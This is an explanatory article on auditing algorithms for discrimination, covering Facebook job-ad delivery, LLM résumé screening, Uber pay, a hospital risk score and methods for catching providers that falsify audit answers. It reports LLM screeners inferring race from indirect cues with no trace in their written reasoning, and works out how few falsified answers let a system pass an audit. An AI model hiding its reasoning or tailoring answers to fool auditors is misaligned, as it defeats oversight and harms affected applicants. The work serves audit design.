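The mix of people who use Facebook could explain one lopsided advert, but not two that lean in opposite directions under the same settings. It is harder to rule out that men are more likely to click on an advert for a mechanic, in which case the software did what the advertiser had asked. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had already ruled out differences in qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They paired jobs that need the same qualifications but have different mixes of men and women, such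 as delivery driver for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where women are more common. Facebook's audiences for the two adverts still differed by gender. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

European equality law does not require proof of intent. A seemingly neutral practice, such as predicting clicks, can be indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Meta, Facebook's owner, told Global Witness that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. That was true but didn't address the test's result, because the test had not targeted anyone by gender and the skew came from Meta's own delivery software.

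Global Witness, Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes took the results to regulators. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the outside test was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. Meta, which knows how its algorithm works, then had to refute that presumption and failed to do so. The institute also found that Meta has a duty to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

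During the case, Meta acknowledged that gender can be among the data the algorithm uses, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The complainants could not have proved this by buying adverts. Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, Anadolu Ajansı reported. The complainants' test had also shown adverts reaching some age groups more than others, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

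KVIA, an American television station, reported that the institute said Facebook must revise the algorithm, but the institute's opinions are not legally binding. The French equalities regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and, according to Anadolu Ajansı, gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta publicly rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

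In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over housing adverts by agreeing to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts delivery so that the audience for an advert looks more like the people eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real adverts. The system reduced the disparities, but adverts reached fewer people for the same money.

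The same study criticises the settlement. Suppose a housing advert reaches 600 men and 400 women. Meta could close the gap by reaching 100 fewer men and 100 more women, but it would also comply by reaching 200 fewer men and no more women, which helps nobody. The settlement also counts impressions instead of people, so showing the advert four times to one woman counts as much as showing it once to each of four women. The researchers built an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers, which suggests the extra cost came from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

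### CVs that differ only in the name

Employers and recruiters now use language models to sort applications, which makes the old CV experiments much cheaper to run. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned names that signalled gender and race, so the groups were equally qualified on average. The models scored women higher than comparable men, but scored Black men lower than comparable white men. At a typical hiring cut-off, these differences changed the chance of getting the job by 1 to 3 percentage points.

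The researchers needed so many CVs because differences of that size are hard to detect. As in the earlier lending example, measuring a gap to within 2 points can take almost 5,000 applications per group, so an audit with a few hundred queries would probably have missed the effect. A 2-point gap is much smaller than the gaps some older experiments with paper CVs found among employers, but a single model can affect every applicant at every company that uses it.

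In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that language models screening job candidates treated racial and gender groups much alike under a simple prompt. They then added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, and every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked with the simple prompt, no longer worked. The models also inferred race from indirect clues such as a candidate's college, and there was no sign of this in their written reasoning.

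The two studies agree about women but disagree about Black men. They used different models, CVs and prompts, and any of these could account for the disagreement. The second study gives good reason to suspect the prompts, because the wording alone produced a large bias there. This makes it difficult to say whether a model is biased in hiring. Auditors need to test the model together with the prompt, filters and cut-off that a particular employer uses.

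Both studies sent CVs to general-purpose models, with prompts the researchers had written, rather than to an employer's actual tool. The companies behind those models have since replaced them. An outsider who wants to test an employer's tool must either get the employer to cooperate or apply for real vacancies under invented names, which is slow and wastes recruiters' time. New York City avoids this problem by requiring employers to commission audits of some hiring tools.

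### Trip records from Uber drivers

Some decisions are visible only to the person they affect. Researchers can't use test accounts to find out what Uber pays its drivers over several years, but drivers can obtain their own records and share them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the study mentioned earlier, Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and union organisers in the UK and collected data on 1.5 million trips from 258 drivers.

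The records covered the periods before and after 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. After the change, drivers earned less per hour and spent more time waiting for jobs. Their pay became less predictable and varied more between drivers. Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and on some trips it exceeded half. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

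The 258 drivers were volunteers, and people who feel badly treated are more likely to volunteer. This would seriously bias an estimate of average earnings, but it matters less for a before-and-after comparison, because unhappy drivers were in the sample throughout. A greater difficulty is that other things changed in the same period. If more drivers joined Uber, for example, each would have waited longer for a job under any pricing rule. The rise in Uber's share is harder to explain away, because the records give both the fare and the driver's pay for the same trip.

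Donated records also contain only what the company chooses to hand over. They include the trips a driver was given, but not how Uber chose between that driver and others nearby. So the researchers could measure the algorithm's effect on drivers' incomes, but they couldn't learn how it worked.

### Patient records and the wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a hospital algorithm that would have passed most of the tests described so far. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input, and patients in the top 3% were automatically considered for these programmes.

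Two records identical except for race would therefore have got the same score, so a matched-pair test would have found no difference. Checking the scores against patients' future medical costs, which they were built to predict, would not have helped either. The algorithm predicted those costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it was calibrated in Northpointe's sense.

A large teaching hospital gave the researchers the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, together with their diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. With this data, which an outsider limited to queries lacks, they could compare the scores with how ill people were. At the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The bills showed that, at the same level of illness, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a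 Black patient, because Black patients got less care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated their needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present this as the effect of replacing cost with a better measure of need, but it came from a simulation. Obermeyer's team swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. When the team trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted active chronic conditions. Changing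 the target nearly doubled the share, a large improvement but much smaller than the better-known rise to 46.5%.

The developer responded unusually well. It repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

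## How can an auditor trust the answers a provider gives?

An outside audit depends on the provider's answers, and the provider can often see what the auditor is asking. In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of adverts, to check how well the company was dealing with scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation (republished by Carrier Management, 2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent adverts. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, until the searches turned up nothing for four days in a row.

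A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries that were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because an advert deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms. The deletions were real, and no search returned a false result. But the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all the adverts in Japan, and the sample was no longer fair once Meta had cleaned up the results of those particular searches. In December 2026 the European Commission said it had found "millions" of deceptive adverts on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

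A provider that answers queries one at a time, like the lender in the earlier examples, could also give the auditor different answers from the ones its customers get. Researchers call this fairwashing. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* cites the precedent of Volkswagen, which built cars that recognised an emissions test and complied with the rules only during the test. Providers of decision systems have a similar opportunity because, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, and many audits go through a special interface that the provider runs.

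### How few false answers are enough

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, the August 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, works out how many answers a provider would have to change to pass a demographic parity test. The argument takes only a few steps. If a group has 200 applicants in the audit set, changing one of their answers moves the group's approval rate by 1/200 and leaves the other group's rate alone. The parity gap therefore also moves by 1/200. A change has the largest effect in the smaller group, so if that group has n_min applicants, no single change can reduce the gap by more than 1/n_min. Let g be the excess gap, meaning the part above the auditor's tolerance. To remove it, the provider needs at least

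m = g × n_min

changed answers, rounded up to a whole number.

The lender in the first section had a gap of 0.15 and a tolerance of 0.10, so its excess was 0.05. With 200 applicants in each group, it could pass by changing ten answers. If it told the auditor that it approved 100 people in group B instead of 90, the group's rate would rise from 45% to 50% and the gap would fall to 0.10. Hiding an excess of 0.01 would take only two false answers out of 400. Unequal groups make this easier. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belonged to the smaller group, a single false answer would move the gap by 0.025.

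An excess of 0.01 is much smaller than the sampling error of a 400-query audit, so hiding it matters only to a lender close to the tolerance. The ten-answer case is more worrying, because it hides a third of the lender's gap. Sending more queries doesn't solve the problem, because with equal groups the provider always has to change the same share of its answers, g/2, which is 2 in 400 or 20 in 4,000.

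An auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether a provider is lying, because an honest and fair provider could have returned the same ones. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies only on the provider's audit interface cannot detect false answers that meet the fairness threshold. The auditor therefore needs either information from another source or a way to keep the provider from knowing which answers will count.

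### Control queries

A control query is one whose true answer the auditor already knows. The true answer is the one the system gives real applicants, whether or not it is a good decision. For example, someone whom a lender refused last week could let the auditor resubmit the same form. If the lender now reports an approval, the auditor has reason to suspect a false answer.

Suppose the provider falsifies m of the n answers in the audit set, and k of the queries are controls. The chance that a particular control is among the falsified answers is m/n. The provider may recognise some controls and answer them truthfully, so let q be the chance that a control passes for an ordinary query. Each control then exposes the provider with probability qm/n. The chance that all k fail to do so is (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, and the chance of detection is

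1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If two of 400 answers are false and q = 0.8, each control has a 0.4% chance of exposing the provider. With five controls, the auditor's overall chance is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. With fifty, it is 18%. Reaching 95% would take about 750 controls, more than the whole audit set. Larger deceptions are easier to catch. If the provider falsifies ten answers, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching it with five controls and a 64% chance with fifty.

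The formula assumes that only a dishonest provider would contradict a control. Whether that is true depends on where the known answers come from. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* suggests either paying crowd workers to label the controls or sending the controls to the provider's public interface beforehand. Crowd workers can supply the correct answer, but an honest provider's model may still get it wrong. In the paper's experiments on credit card customers, the models were right about 82% of the time. If the auditor used five correct outcomes as controls, an honest provider with such a model would contradict at least one about 63% of the time.

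Answers from the public interface avoid this problem, as long as the provider hasn't retrained the model in the meantime. An auditor who finds a mismatch should therefore ask about updates before accusing the provider.

### Comparing two sources

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues extend the comparison with the public service to a large part of the audit. Their auditor compares the audit interface's answers with a trusted stream, a second source of the system's decisions that the provider does not tailor to the auditor. The obvious source is the website or app that ordinary people use, but records donated by users, like the Uber drivers' trips, could also work.

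A single mismatch between the two sources can expose a false answer if both describe every case in the same way, but often they don't. For example, a recruitment company's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public portal accepts only a CV. The auditor then needs a rule for matching the two, which the researchers call a consistency proxy. Their example proxy guesses gender from the ending of a first name and is right for 94.2% of the French names they tested.

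The rule is wrong 5.8% of the time, so the auditor should expect about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons even from an honest provider. The auditor accuses the provider only if there are more than 12, because an honest provider would exceed that number less than 5% of the time.

The researchers had no access to a real platform, so they simulated one. They trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and gave each person one of the most popular French names of 2024. The model gave women a favourable answer 24% as often as men. To reach the four-fifths ratio, the simulated provider had to falsify 32% of its unfavourable answers about women. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, it always detected the manipulation but had fewer queries left to measure fairness.

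If 32% of all the compared answers were false, detection would be almost certain according to the researchers' formula. The 70% figure is lower than that. A likely reason is that many comparisons involved people whose answers the provider had not altered. The 70% figure also can't be relied on in general, because detection ranged from 37% to 80% when the researchers tried other ways of altering the answers.

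The matching rule also has to be accurate enough. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a sharp improvement once its accuracy reaches about 94% to 96%, and conclude that below some minimum no amount of extra data can compensate for the rule's errors. Their own formula contradicts this. If the rule is right with probability p, an honest provider produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − p. If the provider falsifies a share γ of the compared answers, the rate becomes

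γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The difference between the two rates is γ(2p − 1), which is above zero for any rule better than a coin toss. Enough comparisons will therefore always reveal it, and the minimum accuracy the rule needs depends on how many comparisons the auditor can make. Suppose 10% of the compared answers are false. With 127 comparisons, the auditor detects the difference about 94% of the time using a rule that is 94.2% accurate, and about 46% of the time using one that is 80% accurate. With 500 comparisons, the detection rate for the less accurate rule rises to about 93%.

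A more serious danger is that the auditor is mistaken about the rule's accuracy. If the auditor uses the French rule in a country where it is only 85% accurate but keeps the limit of 12 mismatches, an honest provider would exceed the limit about 95% of the time. The auditor has to measure the rule's accuracy on local data from an independent source, such as a census. The provider must have no influence on this measurement, because a provider that persuades the auditor to expect many matching errors can pass off false answers as matching errors.

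This method assesses fairness and honesty separately. A provider can fail on one without failing on the other, and a regulator may want to respond differently to each failure. The method assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditor from its ordinary users.

### Using knowledge the provider doesn't have

An auditor without a second source can sometimes use cases with known correct answers, such as social media posts that independent reviewers have judged acceptable or not. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* studies an auditor who sends such cases to the provider and checks whether the answers are fair and whether enough of them are correct. Changing answers to make them look fair will usually introduce mistakes, and too many mistakes suggest that the answers don't come from the system the provider really uses.

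The auditor has to keep the correct answers private. An audit is worth running only if some set of answers would pass both tests, because otherwise the auditor would know the result in advance. A provider that knows the correct answers can find such a set and return it, whatever its real system does. A public benchmark of any size therefore gives no protection against a determined provider.

Even when answers are private, a provider can falsify some of them without being caught, because an honest provider's model makes mistakes too. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 15% of applicants and the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 20%. In an audit of 400 applications, the lender can add 20 errors without raising suspicion. By the earlier formula, 20 false answers in a group of 200 can hide an excess gap of 0.10. The lender may be able to falsify more than 20 answers, since some false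 answers will happen to correct the model's mistakes.

In the paper's experiments, simulated providers had a similar amount of room and could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers used census data from Minnesota to predict who had a job, and photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling. When they increased the audit set from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap that a provider could hide fell to zero only for smiling, one of the four set-ups they plotted. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models all have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict limit.

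A strict limit can also flag honest providers. In these experiments the limit was the error rate of the most accurate model the researchers could train, so an honest provider with an average model would have failed. The method also fails when the correct answers are equally favourable to both groups, because making the provider's answers fairer then doesn't move them away from the correct ones. The paper proves that the auditor has no chance of detecting the change in this case. Auditing lenders is also difficult because nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

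### Hiding which answers count

An auditor can also leave the provider unsure which answers will count. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* does this with a protocol called R²esPIR. With a candidate set of 2,000 loan applications and an audit set of 400, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on the 2,000 applications, which should resemble the lender's real ones.
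2. The lender answers all of them and commits to its answers by sending the auditor a digest, a short code computed from them. The digest reveals none of the answers, but it would no longer match if the lender changed any of them.
3. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random and retrieves their answers without the lender learning which ones they are.
4. The auditor checks that the retrieved answers match the commitment, calculates the parity gap and compares any control queries with their known answers.

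Step 3 relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without revealing which one. In its simplest form, the auditor sends an encrypted number for every answer in the database, with a 1 for the answer they want and a 0 for each of the others. The encryption allows the lender to do arithmetic on these numbers without decrypting them. The lender multiplies each answer by its encrypted number and adds up the results, but can't tell which number was the 1. Every unwanted answer contributes zero, so when the auditor decrypts the total, they get the answer they wanted.

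Retrieval is fast enough to be practical. In the paper's timings, one retrieval from a 128-kibibyte database took about a millisecond once the set-up was complete, and 2,000 yes-or-no answers need far less space than that. The lender has to run its model on more applications, but the auditor still sees only 400 answers, so the lender reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit.

The paper's claim about security is harder to accept as it stands. It says that the protocol forces a dishonest provider to falsify many more answers. The supporting theorem says something weaker, namely that a certain number of changes is *sufficient* to pass with high probability. The provider might manage with fewer. If N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, n_min its size in the audit set and δ the risk of failure that the provider will accept, the sufficient number is

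(g + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

The square root is a safety margin. The gap in a random audit set will be somewhat larger or smaller than the gap in the candidate set, so a cautious provider has to reduce the candidate gap to well below the tolerance.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the groups are equal, the candidate and audit sets have 2,000 and 400 applications, and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing. By this formula, it has to change 220 answers to hide an excess of 0.01, ten for the excess itself and 210 for the margin. The margin is larger than necessary because the theorem has to hold for any approval rates. If the lender approves about half its applicants, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% chance of passing after about 84 changes. The last column assumes five control queries, with q = 0.8 as before.

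| | False answers | Share | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, provider knows the audit set | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden audit set, no margin, passes about half the time | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden audit set, passes 95% of the time by the normal approximation | about 84 of 2,000 | 4% | 16% |
| Hidden audit set, number sufficient by the theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |

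Without a margin, the provider falsifies exactly the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit and is no easier to catch. However, it is no longer certain to pass, which may deter a bank that would lose its licence if it failed, but not a provider willing to gamble. Because of sampling error, a lender this close to the tolerance would pass about 41% of the time even without falsifying anything.

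The paper also reports tests of the protocol on credit card data, the COMPAS records and Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. In each case a simulated provider tried to hide half of its parity gap. For COMPAS and race, with 50 control queries, hiding the audit set from the provider raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. For the Twitter posts it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the posts. The paper reports that the chance of detection often roughly doubled.

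Much of that doubling comes from how the researchers counted. In all seven experiments, the theorem's margin was larger than the tolerance, so even removing its whole gap would not have put the provider far enough below the tolerance. The researchers assumed it would remove the whole gap anyway and compared it with a provider that removed half, so the first provider falsified about twice the share of answers. In the COMPAS example, they counted 156 false answers. By the normal approximation, about 94 would have given the provider the 80% chance of passing that it wanted, and the auditor would have caught it about 75% of the time, which is better than 68% but well short of 90%.

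Hiding the audit set takes little effort and is worth doing, but it works best with many control queries and reasonably balanced groups. It can't show that the committed answers came from the lender's real model, but zero-knowledge proofs can. It also doesn't stop the lender from changing the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) prove in *Fairness Auditing* that a larger audit leaves less room for later changes but doesn't eliminate it.

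Besides giving false answers, a provider can mislead an auditor by handing over a selection of records that looks both fair and representative. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* proposes that a supervisory authority with access to the full data should test the sample against that data. When several auditors pool their results, one who secretly works for the provider can distort the total. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* proposes that auditors report in rounds, with less weight given to anyone whose reports are inconsistent over time.

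### Why one explanation proves little

Some laws require providers to explain their decisions, so a lender might tell a refused applicant that their income was too low. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a provider that gives a false reason to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their trainers. Someone refused entry can confirm that they are wearing trainers and were turned away. But the explanation implies that the bouncer turns away everybody in trainers, which one person can't check.

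In the same way, a refused applicant can confirm that their income is what the lender says it is, but not that the lender refuses everyone with that income. A discriminatory lender can always find a harmless rule that fits a single decision, because in the extreme case the rule could refuse that one form and approve every other. Explanations can also mislead without a deliberate lie. Le Merrer and Trédan cite earlier research on Facebook's "Why I am seeing this" button, which found the explanations incomplete and potentially misleading.

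An auditor who sees more than one decision can catch a false explanation. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant from group B because of their ethnicity, but says the reason is an income below £31,000. The lender would have approved an identical form from someone in group A. That approval would contradict the explanation, because the second applicant also earns less than £31,000.

A lender that hides discrimination behind harmless reasons must leave contradictions like this somewhere. If a system uses ethnicity, at least one pair of forms that differ only in ethnicity must get different answers. Any reason that mentions only the permitted entries applies equally to both forms, so it can't explain why only one succeeded. This is the matched-pair test from earlier, and the explanation gives the auditor another rule to check.

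Such a pair is hard to find because random queries easily miss rare violations. Le Merrer and Trédan show that, in general, an outsider can do no better than the model's creator could by checking every input, which is rarely practical.

Users could pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for inconsistencies. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that this can take an enormous number of queries, especially when the system uses many features. The number depends heavily on how local the explanations are, meaning how small a range of similar cases each one covers. If an explanation applies only to applicants very like you, only their results can contradict it. If a form has ten entries and each explanation covers a quarter of the range of each entry, there are over a million separate regions. If 10,000 users were spread across them at random, on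 average fewer than 50 pairs would share a region and have explanations to compare.

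## What does a passed audit guarantee about the system used afterwards?

A lender that answers every query truthfully and passes the audit can still install a different model the next day. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what an auditor can still be sure of in that case. They assume that the auditor has kept the answers and can resubmit the same forms at any time, so the new model must match the old one's answers on every audited input. The lender can change all its other answers.

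### Models that agree with the audit

Let H be the set of models the provider might use, h the model it used during the audit, and S the set of audited inputs. The models it could switch to without contradicting itself are

H(h, S) = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}

Consistent models are those that would have given the same answers as the system did during the audit, and each has its own parity gap. In this section, the gap is the approval rate for men minus the rate for women, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The spread is the largest gap among the consistent models minus the smallest. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the gap it reports is within ε of every consistent model's gap. The auditor can achieve this once the spread is 2ε or less, by reporting the midpoint between the largest and smallest gaps.

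How many queries this takes depends on H, which Yan and Zhang assume the auditor knows. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have different incomes, and the lender has declared that its model approves everyone above some cut-off. There are only 1,001 such models. The auditor can find the cut-off in ten queries by repeatedly querying the middle applicant in the range that still contains it, and then knows the model's answer for all 1,000 people. The lender can't change any of those answers and still be using a cut-off that fits the ten audited ones. Ten random queries would typically leave about 18% of the answers unknown.

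Random queries cost more because the sample has to represent every model in H at once. The chance that a sample of n people misleads the auditor by more than ε about one particular model shrinks roughly as e to the power −nε². With |H| models there are |H| chances of being misled, so the auditor needs n to be about

ln|H| / ε²

ignoring constant factors. Estimating the gap of the current model alone takes about 1/ε².

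Yan and Zhang define the cost of the best adaptive strategy, in which each query depends on earlier answers, as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer. If V is the set of models still consistent, then

- Cost(V) = 0 if the spread of V is at most 2ε
- Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V[x, y]) otherwise

where V[x, y] contains the models in V that answer y to input x. The auditor picks the query x that leaves the least work after the worst answer y. No deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case, but Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating this cost is computationally intractable. They therefore offer a practical method that repeatedly guesses the provider's model and picks queries that will either refute the guess or pin down the gap. It needs more queries than the optimum, by a factor that depends on the number of wrong guesses and on the sizes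 of H and of the input space.

Adaptive querying can greatly reduce the number of queries needed for simple models. For some linear models, which add up weighted entries and compare the total with a cut-off, learning the whole model takes about d × ln(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of entries. With ten entries and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 queries instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants. In small experiments on the COMPAS records and on students' exam results, with 20 to 120 queries, Yan and Zhang's method left a smaller spread than random sampling at every number of queries tested.

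But protecting against a later switch can require far more queries than measuring the gap accurately. Adapting one of their examples, suppose the lender refuses all women whichever model it uses, but can approve or refuse each of 10,000 men as it likes. With 24 random queries, the auditor has at least a 90% chance of estimating the gap between men's and women's approval rates to within 0.25. To limit the spread of gaps possible after a switch to 0.25, the auditor must query 7,500 of the men, because the lender can later approve or refuse all the men who weren't queried.

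Yan and Zhang left open whether another property of a model type would better describe how many queries are needed to audit it. Ajarra and Basu (2026) proposed one in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Their auditor learns how the model compares people from different groups, without rebuilding the model. The number of queries depends on how many of these comparisons a model type can alter one at a time. The method handles more than two groups and reveals less of the provider's model.

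### When a model can fit anything

The saving from adaptive queries comes from what one answer implies about others. A cut-off model that approves someone earning £30,000 must also approve someone earning £40,000. A very flexible model may have no such links. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* considers the extreme case, in which H contains every possible way of assigning answers to people, and proves that

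spread = 2 − (share of men audited + share of women audited)

If the auditor has queried 20% of the men and 20% of the women, the provider can still approve or refuse everyone in the other 80% of each group, which moves that group's approval rate by 0.8. The provider can push the two rates in opposite directions, so the difference between them has a spread of 1.6. This spread depends only on the share of each group queried, not on which people the auditor chose or what answers came back, so targeted queries do no better than a random sample with the same numbers of men and women. To bring the spread down to 0.2, the auditor would have to query 90% of everyone.

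This result also holds when the auditor doesn't know what type of model the provider uses, because any set of answers is then possible.

Real models are more flexible than a single cut-off but less flexible than a model that can fit any set of answers. The researchers tested 500 configurations of four common model types: linear models, perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network), decision trees, and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They measured each configuration's capacity by how well it could fit answers assigned by coin toss. They then audited a random 10% of each of three datasets and estimated how much the models consistent with the audit could still differ.

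The spread rose with capacity on all three datasets. On income records from 22,268 people and exam results from 395 students, the most flexible trees could fit any answers, and the spread nearly reached its maximum. On COMPAS, no model type had much capacity, and the effect was weaker. Linear models and perceptrons had almost no spread on the two larger datasets, but they were also hard to audit on the student data, because even a simple model can fit a small dataset closely.

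The configurations that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, so an honest provider who chooses for accuracy would usually have a system that is easy to audit. A dishonest provider can choose a more flexible configuration that is harder to audit, and in most cases this reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### How far can the gap rise?

The spread includes changes in both directions. Verma and colleagues ask how far a provider with unlimited freedom can widen the existing gap, even if the auditor has placed the queries as well as possible. Their lower limit on the increase is

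(N − B) / s_max

where N is the number of people whose answers the provider would want to change, B is the number of people audited, and s_max is the size of the larger group. If N is less than B, the limit is zero.

If the lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the gap in approval rates is 0.05. The lender could widen it by approving the 500 refused men and refusing the 450 approved women, so N is 950. An auditor with 400 queries can protect at most 400 of those answers. Changing each of the other 550 moves the gap by 1/1,000, so the gap rises by 0.55 to 0.60. A lender that passed the audit with a tolerance of 0.10 is now at six times that limit, even though all 400 audited answers are the same.

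Verma and colleagues call the limit exact when the groups are equal in size. This is true if the provider only wants to favour men further. Their measure of unfairness ignores direction, however, and the lender could do more harm by reversing the gap. All 400 queries went to refused men and approved women, so nothing stops the lender from refusing every man and approving every woman. Spreading the queries more evenly reduces this risk but gives the lender more room in the original direction:

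| Where the 400 queries go | Largest gap favouring men | Largest gap favouring women |
|---|---|---|
| All to refused men and approved women | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A typical random sample of 200 men and 200 women | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Half to refused men and approved women, half to approved men and refused women | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two gaps in each row add up to 1.60, as the random-sampling theorem requires. Targeting can move the range of possible gaps but can't shrink it. An auditor who cares about both directions can at best keep the gap from exceeding 0.80.

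When the groups differ in size, the limit can understate the danger, because changing one answer moves the smaller group's rate further. Suppose there are only 200 women, 90 of them approved, and the auditor has 50 queries. The formula gives an increase of 0.54, but the lender can achieve 0.70 even if the auditor uses all 50 queries on approved women.

The best placement of queries is also hard to achieve. The auditor has to query men the system refuses and women it approves, but would need to know its decisions already to find them all.

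### Is the worst case realistic?

An actual model can't set every answer independently. Verma and colleagues searched two types of model, logistic regression (a linear model) and a small neural network, for the most biased model consistent with the audited answers. The gaps rose by much less than the formula allows. For logistic regression on COMPAS, auditing about 50 people was enough to leave very little room for the gap to grow.

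That reassurance depends on the provider using the type of model it declared, which an outsider can't confirm from answers alone. The lender could store the 400 audited forms and their answers in a table, and send every other form to whichever model it prefers. An outsider would see a single system that agrees perfectly with the audit.

The worst case also leaves out the lender's losses. Raising the gap to 0.60 means reversing 550 decisions because of the applicant's sex, and if the original decisions were any good, this would bring more defaults and turn away reliable customers. The accuracy loss of under one point reported above comes from choosing a flexible type of model, and doesn't include any loss from using that flexibility to discriminate as much as possible. A lender interested in profit would more plausibly return to the model it had originally wanted, with a gap of perhaps 0.15.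 That takes as few as 100 changed answers, and the lender is free to change 1,600.

The third assumption, that the population is fixed and known, makes audits look stronger than they are. The worked example audits a fifth of everyone the lender will ever assess. If a lender had 100,000 applicants a year, half of them women, a 400-person audit would cover only 0.4% of them, and the spread for an unrestricted model would be 1.992 out of a possible 2. Next year's applicants will mostly be new people, and the audit did not fix the model's answers for them. Any protection they have comes from the links between similar cases, which a real model, unlike a lookup table, tends to preserve.

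### How quickly does a certificate go out of date?

Providers also change models without intending to deceive. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models from several providers decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. Thirteen months after the first audit, in September 2025, only one of its four models was still available as audited. Providers had retired two of the others and withdrawn the third from the service Facchini had used to access it.

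The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the same name in September 2026 but answered identical prompts differently. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French over white American names had disappeared. Together, the nine measured effects had changed by more than chance would explain, although no single change passed the strictest statistical test. The 2025 records don't include the name of the model that answered, so the comparison assumes the program called the right one.

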